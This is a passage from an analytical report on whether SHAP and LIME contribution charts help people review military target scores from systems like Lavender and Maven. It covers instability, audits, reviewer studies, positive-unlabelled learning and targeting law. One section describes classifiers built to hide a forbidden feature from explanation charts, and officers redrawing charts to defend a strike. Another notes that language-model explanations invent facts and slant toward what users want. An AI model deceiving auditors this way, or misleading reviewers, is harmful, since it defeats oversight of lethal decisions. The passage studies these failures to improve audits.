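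This matters more for a network that recognises vehicles in radar images than for a classifier with yes-or-no features, and it doesn't apply to decision trees, which have no useful gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues proposed making the maps more robust by smoothing out the bends. Averaging the slopes over many slightly altered copies of the image has a similar effect because, in the example, the slopes of +20 and −20 would cancel.

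### What more sampling can cure

More computation can reduce sampling noise in the charts. For the 45,000 borrowers, *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* reports that raising the background sample from 100 people to 1,600 cut the share of comparisons with a different top three features from 49 to 19 percent. On a small diabetes dataset, using every training record reduced that share to almost zero. On the German loan data, it was still between 9 and 13 percent for the neural networks, probably because the program tried only 1,024 of the 65,536 possible feature groups.

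Averaging several runs also helps, and the computing time is manageable. The researchers needed about 24 hours on one processor to explain 9,000 borrowers, or just under ten seconds each. At that speed, one chart for each of the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked would take about four days, and five charts for each person would take about three weeks. An army could buy more processors, or use a tree model with TreeSHAP, which does not sample.

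As a shortcut, some programs replace the background population with a few typical records calculated by a clustering algorithm. Charts made this way barely change from run to run, so a test of repeatability alone would favor them. But for 78 to 90 percent of the borrowers, they gave a different top three from the chart that used all the training data. When the classifier was a decision tree, a random sample of 100 people gave a different top three in only 6 percent of cases, compared with 89 percent for the clustered records.

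More sampling brings the bars closer to the exact SHAP values for a given classifier, reference and feature coding. Those values may still mislead, as the man's handset bar does with any amount of sampling.

Averaging charts from different classifiers can also produce a total that matches neither classifier's score. Averaging the charts from the original classifier and from 25C + 35H gives contact 32.5 points, handsets 27.5 and the site 5, on top of a starting value of 5. The total is 70, but one classifier gave the man 80 and the other gave him 60. The average might help an engineer decide which features to trust, but it doesn't explain the score on the reviewer's screen.

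### Charts that hide a feature

Taking more samples does not help when someone has designed the classifier to deceive the chart. Slack and colleagues (2020) built classifiers that relied on race or gender but whose LIME and SHAP charts attributed the decisions to harmless features. These classifiers made almost the same decisions about real people as openly biased ones. Chauhan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the COMPAS data about defendants and got nearly identical results. Such charts can be perfectly stable because the deception works on every run.

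People can also mislead an auditor without changing the classifier. One way, called fairwashing, is to supply a simple surrogate model that agrees with most of the scores and appears fair. Laberge and colleagues (2023) showed that a biased choice of background sample can make SHAP attributions misleading. Regrouping a feature can have a similar effect, and Hwang and colleagues warned that it could make a discriminatory model look neutral.

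All these experiments used civilian data such as loan and court records. No targeting system is publicly known to show its reviewers contribution charts, so there is no documented case of anyone falsifying one in targeting. But it is possible to work out who might have a reason to do so and what they would need.

| Who | Possible reason | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | To keep a contract, or to hide a feature that the buyer has forbidden | The classifier, the chart software or the reference data |
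| The unit that uses the tool | To defend past strikes, or to keep the tool in service | The chart's settings |
| Someone who feeds in false data | To put a rival on the list, or to keep a fighter off it | The records that the classifier reads |

The vendor has the best opportunity to manipulate the chart. Suppose a defence ministry forbids target scores based on religion, but the vendor finds that the classifier is less accurate without it. The vendor then has a reason to use religion and hide it. If the ministry can run the classifier but not read its code, it may rely on LIME or KernelSHAP, both of which Slack and colleagues showed can be fooled. Defenders of these methods count it as an advantage that the buyer doesn't need the code, but relying on them without the code leaves the buyer open to this deception.

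A unit that wanted to defend its tool would need less skill, because it could choose among charts made without tampering. In the loan study, the leading feature changed across five ordinary runs for two-thirds of the borrowers. After a strike that killed the wrong man, an officer could redraw the chart with new random samples, another method or another reference until the longest bar belonged to the most convincing report. Each chart would be a correct output of standard software, so an investigator who saw only the last one would have no reason to doubt it.

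An outsider usually cannot alter the classifier but can still change a score by feeding in false data. If an informant invents a contact between a man and a listed person, the man's score rises and his chart shows a bar for contact. The chart accurately reflects the classifier, and redrawing it would give the same result. Changing the chart without changing the score would require detailed knowledge of the classifier and fine control over its inputs, so this is the least likely threat. The chart is of some use against invented reports because it shows the reviewer which report most needs a second source.

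### How well the defences work

Chauhan and colleagues tested a simple defence, multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value, because they had noticed that the two methods fail differently. They varied the accuracy of the part of the doctored classifier that the deception depends on, from 0 to 1. SHAP began to fail gradually at an accuracy of about 0.5, while LIME failed abruptly at about 0.75. The combined method, which they call SHLIME, kept the accuracy of its explanations above 0.8 until about the same point as LIME, then declined more gradually.

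The test of SHLIME, which combines SHAP and LIME, was easier than a real attempt at concealment would be, because the doctored classifiers were built to deceive LIME or SHAP, not the combination. The paper acknowledges that a fair comparison would need a classifier designed against SHLIME, which was too large a task for the project. It used one dataset and did not check how well SHLIME explains a classifier that has not been doctored.

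The combined bars would also be hard to read. In the worked example, SHAP and the equal-weights version of LIME both give 40, 20 and 10 points, so their products are 1,600, 400 and 100. These don't add up to the score, and they make contact look 16 times as important as the site instead of 4 times. If both methods gave a feature a negative value, the product would be positive, so a feature that lowered the score would seem to raise it. SHLIME might help alert auditors, but reviewers shouldn't see its bars.

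*Rule of Thumb* (2026) proposes a different explanation method and claims that it is invulnerable to this kind of concealment. Its test follows the design of Slack and colleagues, with race as the hidden feature in two datasets and gender in the third. It also uses classifiers built to mislead SHAP and LIME, so it does not show whether a classifier built to mislead the new method would succeed.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations added afterwards instead of inspecting the model directly. Better charts may make deception harder, but on this evidence they can't replace inspecting the model.

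### What an auditor should demand

An auditor should first require chart settings that nobody can change from case to case. Before the system is used, its designers would write down the method, software version, bands and groups of features, background sample size and random seed. The system would then save every chart a reviewer saw, with these settings and the classifier version. This would stop a unit from choosing a convenient chart after a strike, because the auditor could compare it with the saved one.

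Fixing the seed makes a chart repeatable but hides how much it would vary with other seeds. The auditor should therefore ask for several runs with different seeds, and for the range of each bar as well as its average. For the German applicant with the unstable chart, the savings account ranked between first and fourth across five runs and made the top three in three of them. Patel's comparison with plain reruns also helps, because if regrouping a feature moves a bar no further than a rerun does, the regrouping probably isn't a problem.

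The auditor also needs access to the classifier itself, to read the code, change one feature at a time in realistic records and check whether the scores move. The auditor would also have to confirm that this is the same classifier that scores people. Secrecy makes this harder but not impossible, since a ministry could require vendors to open their systems to an inspector with a security clearance. A readable scorecard would make the inspection much shorter, as Rudin would point out, though someone would still have to check that the army was using it.

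Finally, the auditor should have the reference data. Publishing it in full would be wrong if it consisted of surveillance records on ordinary residents. The army could instead publish a description of the reference group, including its size, dates and how common each feature was, and give the records only to the auditor. The auditor could then redraw a random sample of the saved charts. If the settings, classifier and reference data were all as the army claimed, the new charts should match the old ones.

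None of these checks compares the charts of different classifiers. Engineers usually train several candidates before choosing one, and Thackshanaramana proposes keeping them and averaging the rank correlations between their charts for each person. When the average for four models was above 0.7, a fifth model's chart agreed with theirs 89.2 percent of the time, compared with 34.1 percent when the average was below 0.5. Thackshanaramana admits that these cut-offs have no statistical guarantee, and suggests sending cases with low averages to a human. In targeting, every case is already supposed to go to a human, so a low average would help only if it led to more time for review or gave the reviewer a reason to ask for more evidence.

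## Do reviewers decide better with a chart?

Even if an auditor confirms that a chart matches the classifier and that nobody has tampered with it, a reviewer may decide no better with the chart than with the score alone. Only experiments on people can show whether the chart helps. Outside DARPA's programme, researchers have run such experiments with clinicians, fraud analysts, police officers and soldiers. The explanations often changed people's trust or confidence but less often improved their decisions.

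### Agreement, accuracy and caught errors

In an invented example, 100 people score above the threshold. Eighty are fighters and 20 are civilians whom the classifier has picked by mistake. Two equally skilled groups of analysts review all 100, and only one group sees the charts.

| | Score only | Score and chart |
|---|---|---|
| People approved as targets | 72 | 88 |
| Fighters among them | 64 | 72 |
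| Civilians among them | 8 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 76 |
| Classifier's mistakes caught | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

The analysts with charts agree with the classifier more often but are no more accurate, because eight extra wrong approvals cancel out eight extra correct ones. They also approve twice as many civilians. A study that measured only agreement might report that charts build trust, and one that measured only accuracy would report no difference.

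Some researchers also record each person's answer before and after the software gives its advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, uses two such measures:

positive AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers where the AI was right

positive self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers where the AI was wrong

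When positive self-reliance falls, people are more often giving up correct judgements to follow the AI's mistakes. For example, an analyst might correctly recognise a man as a civil defence worker, then change his mind on seeing a score of 80.

### Experiments up to 2023

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists working with SHAP charts and explainable boosting machines, and surveyed 197 more. Few could accurately describe what the displays showed, and many trusted them too much. Intelligence analysts would probably find the charts at least as hard to read, since data scientists build models for a living.

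Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, asked online workers to judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law-school entrance test. Their AI was about as accurate as the workers. Its advice helped, but adding explanations didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023, JAMA) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. Advice from a reasonably good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with heat maps, a difference that could easily be chance. The biased model's heat maps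 highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, but this did not alert most of the clinicians to the fault.

Studies of image classification have had similar results. In two studies reported in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder* (Müller, Thoß and colleagues, 2023), people classified images no better with heat maps than without, even when the maps highlighted the relevant areas. In another study, heat maps helped people discover a model's general biases but did not help them understand its individual failures.

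### Fraud analysts with SHAP charts

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, is the study most relevant to target scores because fraud analysts, like reviewers of targets, see a person's score and must accept or reject it under time pressure. The 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 case reviews covering financial transactions, credit applications, maternal health and other risks. They saw the model's score, a SHAP bar chart and short written reasons based on the bars, then decided whether the case was a risk and rated their own confidence.

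The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP with a condition that had no explanation. The versions differ in how they fill in missing features. The charts all had the same design, so only the contributions varied.

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The best version raised the odds of a correct decision (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 19 percent and the worst lowered them by 24 percent, but both differences could be due to chance. The study is too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. The effects on confidence were clearer, with three versions raising the odds that an analyst would report higher confidence by 49 to 58 percent.

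The accuracy of the score mattered much more than the chart. For each step up on the study's scale of score error, the odds of a correct decision fell by 81 percent. One step would reduce an analyst's accuracy from 80 percent to 43 percent. The odds of higher confidence fell by only 20 percent per step. Analysts lost more confidence when the model was uncertain, but this barely affected their accuracy. A confidently wrong score is therefore especially dangerous, and the civil defence worker with a listed cousin and several lost phones would receive such a score.

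Professional analysts worked about 12 percent faster than the other participants in a typical case but were no more accurate.

The study also tested different references. Charts that compared each case with a row of zeros, like the imagined person with none of the features in the worked example, did best on a deletion test, but analysts found them the most confusing and took about 16 percent longer over a typical case. Analysts found the charts clearest when the program drew a value for each missing feature separately from the population.

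Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, so they had little reason to want an unfavourable result. They note that the experiment could not show how analysts adapt to the charts over months of use.

### Soldiers, cadets and police officers

*Black Box Warfare*, the largest known experimental study with military staff, tested a replica of an AI system used in targeting on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants showed strong algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, especially when an attack would cause a lot of collateral damage. Many people fear the opposite problem in such systems, automation bias, where users rely too much on the machine. Adding explanations reduced the reluctance and, according to the abstract, led to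 more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations.

This is the best evidence that explanations influence soldiers' decisions about targets, but it mainly concerns whether they agree with recommendations. Being less reluctant to agree is an improvement only if the recommendations are right. In the invented example above, the analysts with charts were less reluctant, and they approved eight more civilians as targets. One commenter on the post says the second experiment showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. If so, they saw something closer to the underlying evidence than to a contribution chart.

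In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured mistakes directly. They gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task.

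In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the modeled chance of following it was 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Both groups rejected correct advice more often, in 44 to 45 percent of trials.

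Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study can't prove it. The cadets were also more accurate in practice rounds, with 77 percent correct against 52 percent for the public, which is close to guessing. Their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference.

The experiment doesn't test charts, because the advice came without any explanation. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' results suggest that a trained reviewer might respond sensibly to seeing the classifier's measured error rate on screen, if the army had an honest figure to show.

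Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, tested explanations on 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants chose one of four places to patrol, using an officer's notes and an AI recommendation. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw the reasons for it as text, graphics or both. The text gave a percentage for each major factor, such as past crimes or the weather, so it resembled a contribution chart in words. However, the AI was hypothetical, and the researchers wrote its reasons from a template.

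Officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust in the AI, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, against 41 for the other officers. There were only 12 officers, split into four groups, so this difference may not hold in a larger sample. No form of explanation made the officers or the other participants better at following the AI when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Officers chose the correct place about four times out of eight, and the other participants about three times. The researchers designed the task so that always following the AI would give four correct answers and always following the notes would give five.

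Half the officers said they reasoned for themselves before looking at the recommendation. Some participants without police experience looked at the recommendation first, and 12 of them wrote that they accepted the AI's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 30 people to analyse 50 media articles with or without an AI tool. This design can show whether the tool is useful, but it cannot separate the effect of its explanations from the effect of its answers.

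### When explanations help

The favourable results come mostly from tasks in which people can check an explanation by eye. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. In both groups, people who saw a heat map with the AI's answer did better than those who saw only the answer, and the factory workers' median error rate was five times lower. If a map highlights a scratch, the worker can see whether the scratch is there. People could probably check the accurate explanations in the cooking-video study in the same way.

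A contribution chart could do something similar by linking each bar to the report behind it, but none of these studies tested such a chart with intelligence reports.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles. People who had AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no AI (4,589 participants). The comparison that matters for charts is between AI advice with and without explanations (7,706 participants), and there the explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true gain may be smaller still. An earlier meta-analysis of nine articles also found a positive effect.

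Contributions, similar examples and counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the answer, did not differ significantly in their effect. Haag theorizes that results are mixed because people perform better when the information matches the task. Contributions suit the task of finding out what moved a score, but the reviewer has to decide whether a man is a fighter, which takes further reasoning that he must do himself.

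Other research suggests training may help more than a better chart. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) cites an experiment in which a short tutorial about an AI's limitations reduced over-reliance on it. An army could show new reviewers past cases in which the score was wrong, including some with convincing charts.

### Reviewing targets in Maven

None of these participants worked at the pace that journalists describe in the US military's Maven Smart System, which suggests potential targets. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, cited in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the system now draws on more than 179 data feeds. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models, and 5,000 afterwards.

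Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it. He found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little information about why the machine had flagged them. This is one man's experience, and Maven relies heavily on computer vision. Manson doesn't say that it scores people for likeness to known fighters. But short experiments rarely capture this kind of change in attitude. The cadets and the Israeli personnel were wary of a system that was new to them, and a few months of mostly correct suggestions might have made them less so.

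Kahn and colleagues report that one Army corps used Maven before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq, with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If 20 people working eight hours each had to check 5,000 targets in a day, they would have just under two minutes per target. In the Dutch study, participants without police experience took about that long to choose a place to patrol, and usually chose wrongly. Nobody has published how many people check Maven's suggestions, so the real time could be longer or shorter.

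Reading a chart would take little of those two minutes. In the fraud study, even the slowest charts added only about 16 percent to the time for a typical case. Checking the report behind the longest bar takes longer, and a reviewer without time to do that gains little from knowing which report to check.

The US military says that commanders always make the final decision. In an interview published in April (Hendrix 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*), Manson said that American forces had hit about 12,000 targets in Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours. She added that AI was not necessarily the reason for this speed, although US Central Command has said that AI sometimes cuts steps from hours or days to seconds.

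Congress heard similar concerns in September. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", because the person who presses it often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A contribution chart could supply some of the information but not the time or the authority. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, called for more AI training and asked whether anyone could audit the decisions afterwards.

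Individual reviewers may not be the main source of error. Kahn and colleagues doubt the reports that officers using Lavender had only seconds for each decision, and put more weight on the confidence level that commanders would accept. They also warn that official procedures might call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants. A reviewer who followed such a procedure would approve the wrong people even if he understood his chart perfectly.

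### Putting the chart into words

Designers could replace the bars with a sentence, which a hurried reviewer might find easier to read. The simplest way is a fixed template. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026) describes a program that computes SHAP contributions for a tree model and turns each feature that raised the prediction into a phrase. For the man who scores 80, such a program might write, "Contact with a listed person raised the score most (+40), followed by frequent change of handset (+20) and frequent presence near a flagged site (+10)." The sentence will match the chart if the program has no bugs, but it will also repeat the chart's flaws. A reviewer who subtracts the 20 points for handset changes will still get the wrong score.

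A language model can write a more fluent explanation. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story!*, gave SHAP values to a language model and asked it to write a short account of each prediction. More than 90 percent of the members of the public they surveyed found the accounts convincing. This shows that the accounts are plausible, but not whether they match the chart.

In *How Good Is My Story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) checked whether summaries written by language models gave the features in the right order, with the right signs and values. They found that the models sometimes made things up. An army could run such checks automatically and reject any summary that failed.

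Some additions would pass these checks. For example, a language model might write that the man "often changes handset, which suggests that he is trying to avoid surveillance, adding 20 points". The order, sign and number are correct, but the classifier has no feature for trying to avoid surveillance. It only learned that people on the list change handsets often. A reviewer could easily mistake the language model's guess about the man's motive for a finding from the intelligence.

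Letting people ask the software questions doesn't prevent over-reliance either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* compared a chat assistant with a dashboard of explanations in an experiment with 306 people. Those who used the chat felt they understood the AI better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much. A version of the chat assistant that ran on a large language model made the over-reliance worse.

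This matters for Maven, which already includes language models such as Anthropic's Claude. Manson says the US military knows these models' output can include made-up facts and be slanted toward what users want to hear, but does not yet have sufficient fixes. Until it does, a fixed template would be a safer way to write the sentence beside a target, even if reviewers found it dull.

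## Does the chart say anything about the person?

If the chart matches the classifier, its reference is stated, and it has not been tampered with, a reviewer with time to read it can see how the classifier arrived at a score of 80 for this man. What he can learn about the man from it depends on what the classifier learned and from whom.

### Learning from a list and a crowd

In his 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 described a tool that, according to Human Rights Watch, uses positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both classes, such as loans that people repaid and loans they didn't. An army looking for fighters has examples of only one class, the people it believes belong to an armed group, and doesn't know the status of anyone else.

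Human Rights Watch describes the people who are not on the list as negative examples. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, define the method differently. In their account, a person without a label may belong to either class, because he may be a member whom nobody has found yet. If x stands for a person's features, then

Pr(listed | x) = e(x) × Pr(member | x)

where e(x) is the chance that the army has already listed a member with those features. The army wants the last term, but its records show only who is on the list.

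In the simplest version of the method, engineers train a classifier to tell listed people from everyone else, treating everyone else as civilians. The classifier estimates Pr(listed | x), which is lower than the probability of membership because many members are not on the list. The engineers then assume that e(x) is the same number, c, for every member, and divide the classifier's output by c.

Suppose a city has 100,000 residents, of whom 2,000 are members, and the army has listed 500 of them, so c is 0.25. Of 1,000 people with a certain combination of features, 400 are members and 100 are on the list. The classifier gives each of the 1,000 a score of 10 percent, and dividing by 0.25 gives 40 percent, the true share of members in the group.

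But the army can count only the 500 people on its list and has to estimate the 2,000 members. If it believed there were 4,000, it would set c at 0.125 and give the same people 80 percent. If it believed there were 1,000, it would give them 20 percent. On a chart that splits this probability into bars, every bar would double or halve too. The order of the people would not change, so the army needs c only if it reads the score as a probability.

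### How the army found the people on its list

Dividing by a single number works only if the listed members are a random sample of all members. Bekker and Davis call this assumption "selected completely at random" and note that most methods rely on it. *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still calls it standard. The assumption is convenient because it turns the problem into ordinary classification, but *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) observes that most data of this kind is biased. The labelled examples may be the easiest to find or the most obvious.

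An intelligence service that listens to phones will mostly find members who use phones. Suppose 1,000 residents often call listed people, and 100 of these callers are members, 40 of them listed by the army. Another 1,000 residents carry messages by hand, and 400 of these couriers are members, but the army has listed only 20 of them. The classifier learns that 4 percent of the callers and 2 percent of the couriers are on the list, so it ranks the callers higher, although a courier is four times as likely to be a member. A caller's chart would show a long bar for contact with listed people. The bar would correctly show what raised the score, but much of its length would come from how the service collects intelligence.

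Bekker and Davis show that biased selection preserves the ranking if the chance of being listed rises with the chance of being a member, as when doctors diagnose the clearest cases of a disease first. In the example, listening to phones breaks that condition because it finds the less suspicious group more easily.

Engineers can try to correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of members the army rarely finds. Each listed caller would count as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people and each listed courier as 1/0.05 = 20, which recovers the true figures of 100 and 400. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such a correction with neural networks. It raised the accuracy of one common method from 87.8 to 92.5 percent on pictures of handwritten digits, but only from 69.2 to 69.4 percent on records from a database of Alzheimer's patients.

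The correction also requires an estimate of e(x) for each kind of member, and Wang and colleagues warn that estimates that are too low, especially those close to zero, can cause large errors. If the army had found 5 percent of the couriers but believed it had found 1 percent, each listed courier would count as 100 people instead of 20. To estimate the percentage correctly, the army would need to know how many couriers it had missed.

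### Likeness and conduct

Even with a perfect list, a bar shows only how far a feature moved a man's score towards the scores of the people on the list. A man who fires rockets may get a low score if he lives unlike anyone on the list. The chart also draws features that describe conduct, such as visiting a weapons store, in the same way as features that describe circumstances, such as being 25 years old, living in a certain district or having a cousin on the list.

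Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, makes a similar point about civilians who join in the fighting. The software could label a person as such a civilian if he shares enough characteristics with someone the military has identified as one. The label would then describe his resemblance to another person, although a reader could easily take it as a description of what he did.

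Mistakes on the list make this worse. Positive-unlabelled learning assumes that everyone on the list is a member, and allows for doubt only about people who are not on it. In *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, written for Fortune, Meyer (2024) relayed the +972 investigation's claim that Lavender's training data included some civil defence workers, but could not verify it.

Suppose the city has 400 civil defence workers, who are the only residents who often call the emergency dispatch centre, and 50 of them are among the 500 people on the army's list. Then 12.5 percent of the people who often call the centre are on the list, compared with 0.45 percent of everyone else. The classifier learns that frequent calls to the centre are a strong sign of membership, so the other 350 workers get higher scores, and their charts show a long bar for those calls. The bar is faithful to the classifier,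 but it would disappear if the engineers removed the 50 names from the list and retrained, although none of the 350 had done anything differently.

In the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Andersin instead describes Lavender as ordinary supervised learning, but the wrong labels would do the same damage to such a system. She adds that these systems are only as reliable as their data and labels, and that broad or ambiguous categories lead to systematic errors.

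The categories were reportedly broad at times, as when the definition of a Hamas operative was widened to include police and civil defence workers. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets* quotes an intelligence source who told the Guardian that such people "help the Hamas government, but they don’t really endanger soldiers". It is unclear whether the wider definition changed the training list, the threshold or only the way officers used the results. Human Rights Watch is worried about the list because the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to such groups. A classifier trained on definitions like these could learn the habits of activists, and its charts would accurately show how those habits contributed to a person's score.

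### Contribution, evidence and cause

The man's 40-point bar for contact shows that the classifier used the contact report, but the bar would be just as long if the report were false. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the contact report is true and an 80 percent chance that the handset report is, and that the two are independent. The man belongs above the threshold only if both are true, and the chance of that is 56 percent. His chart shows a score of 80 but not this uncertainty. If both reports rest on the same belief about who carries the phone, they are not independent, and a single mistake makes both false.

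Reports can also be out of date. After a 2026 strike on a school in Minab, internal American investigations suggested that old data had led the targeting process to wrongly identify the school as a military base, according to a New York Times report cited in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*. The internal report attributed the mistake to human error, not the technology. The target was a building, and there is no sign that a contribution chart was involved, but a chart built on the same records would have faithfully reflected the old data. Designers could print the date and reliability of each report beside its bar, because reviewers would need this information and the attribution method doesn't provide it.

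A true report may still be weak evidence. Its strength depends on how much more common the fact is among members than among other people:

odds of membership after the report = odds before × (share of members with the feature ÷ share of others with it)

In the city with 2,000 members among 100,000 residents, the odds that a randomly chosen resident is a member are 1 to 49. Suppose that before a siege, 60 percent of members and 10 percent of other residents often change handsets. An accurate report that a resident does so multiplies the odds by six and raises the probability of membership from 2 to 11 percent. During the siege, 95 percent of members and 90 percent of other residents often change handsets, so the same report leaves the probability at about 2 percent. The man's handset bar is 20 points in both periods if nobody has retrained the classifier and the reference person has none of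 the features.

A bar doesn't show a cause either. Changing phones doesn't make anyone a fighter, and a fighter may change phones because the last one broke. Andersin notes that decision-support software can find correlations but cannot establish causation. A reviewer may still read a motive into the bar for phone changes, as a language model might when it puts the chart into words. To learn why the man changes phones, the reviewer has to ask someone who knows him or find out what happened to the phones.

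### Most of the people flagged

Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of the 2,000 members and 2 percent of the 98,000 other residents. It flags 1,800 members and 1,960 people who are not members, so 52 percent of the 3,760 people on the list are there by mistake, even though the classifier sounds accurate.

The share depends heavily on how many members there are, which the army can only estimate.

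| Members among 100,000 residents | Members flagged | Others flagged | Members as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 1,990 | 18% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 1,960 | 48% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and so is any given man's chart, provided the reference stays the same. But he is probably a civilian if the city has 500 members, and probably not if it has 10,000.

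Intelligence officers reported that 90 percent of Lavender's selections were correct, which is a different measure. To reach that figure in a city with 2,000 members, the classifier would have to flag only about 0.2 percent of the other residents, a tenth as many. Mistakes with such rates are easy to make. In a similar example for facial recognition, Andersin applies a false-match rate of 0.1 percent to 200,000 people and reports 2,000 wrong identifications, but the correct number is 200.

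An army that uses positive-unlabelled learning would also struggle to measure its false-alarm rate. It can hold back some of the listed members and count how many the classifier finds, but this will overstate how well the classifier detects members if the listed ones are easier to find than the rest. It has no list of confirmed civilians to test the classifier on, and it can't count every unlisted person flagged as a false alarm, because some of them are members. Somebody would have to investigate a random sample of the people flagged.

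If the classifier is the one in the worked example, the 3,760 people it selects have only two different charts among them. All of them have contact with a listed person and often change handsets, so their charts differ only in whether there is also a bar for the flagged site. The charts of the 1,960 people selected by mistake look the same as those of the 1,800 members, unless one group visits the site more.

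A classifier with hundreds of features would produce many more distinct charts, but a fighter and a civilian with the same features would still get the same chart. The chart contains no information about membership that was not already in the features. It can only help the reviewer see which features mattered to the score.

To tell members from non-members, the reviewer needs information from outside the man's row in the database. Suppose an independent source, such as an informant's account or a recording, confirms 80 percent of the members and wrongly confirms 5 percent of the others. The reviewer would then approve 1,440 members and wrongly approve 98 other people, so 94 percent of those he approved would be members. No improvement to the chart could separate the two groups this way, though the check would still miss 360 members.

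Without such a check, the classifier's mistakes could end up in the training data for the next one. If the army approved all 3,760 people and added them to its list of known members, more than half of the new names would be wrong, and the next classifier would learn from them. Its charts would then accurately show patterns learned from the previous classifier's mistakes. There is no public evidence that any army does this, but an auditor should ask how names get onto the list.

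### The legal question

The law requires the reviewer to assess the man rather than his score. Andersin sets out the main rules from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants and may attack only military targets. Civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". Israel has not joined the protocol, but Andersin treats these rules as customary law, which binds every state.

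Lawyers disagree about what counts as direct participation in hostilities and who counts as a member of an armed group. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, a member is someone whose continuing role is to take a direct part in hostilities, which leaves out political and welfare staff. Some governments and scholars define membership more broadly. A list of people "affiliated with Hamas" may therefore include people whom the law protects, and someone may score high for resembling them.

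A civilian who carried ammunition in the spring may have regained his protection by the autumn. A feature that counts handset changes or contacts over a year cannot show that, and neither can its bar in the chart. Andersin argues that deciding whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities requires a judgement about the particular circumstances, including the person's intentions, rather than a number.

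The protocol requires armies to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population reverses this by casting suspicion on people whom the law presumes to be civilians. The law doesn't specify what percentage of doubt triggers this rule. But in the city with 2,000 members, a reviewer who knew only that the software had flagged a man would have to conclude that he was probably a civilian, however long the bars on his chart were.

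Armies must also do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of decision support software into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location. For a target score, someone has to decide which kinds of people the army may lawfully attack, whether this man is one of them, and whether the man at the address is the man in the file. A contribution chart bears only on the second decision. Even a perfect chart for the right file would not show whether the phone used to locate him now belongs to his brother.

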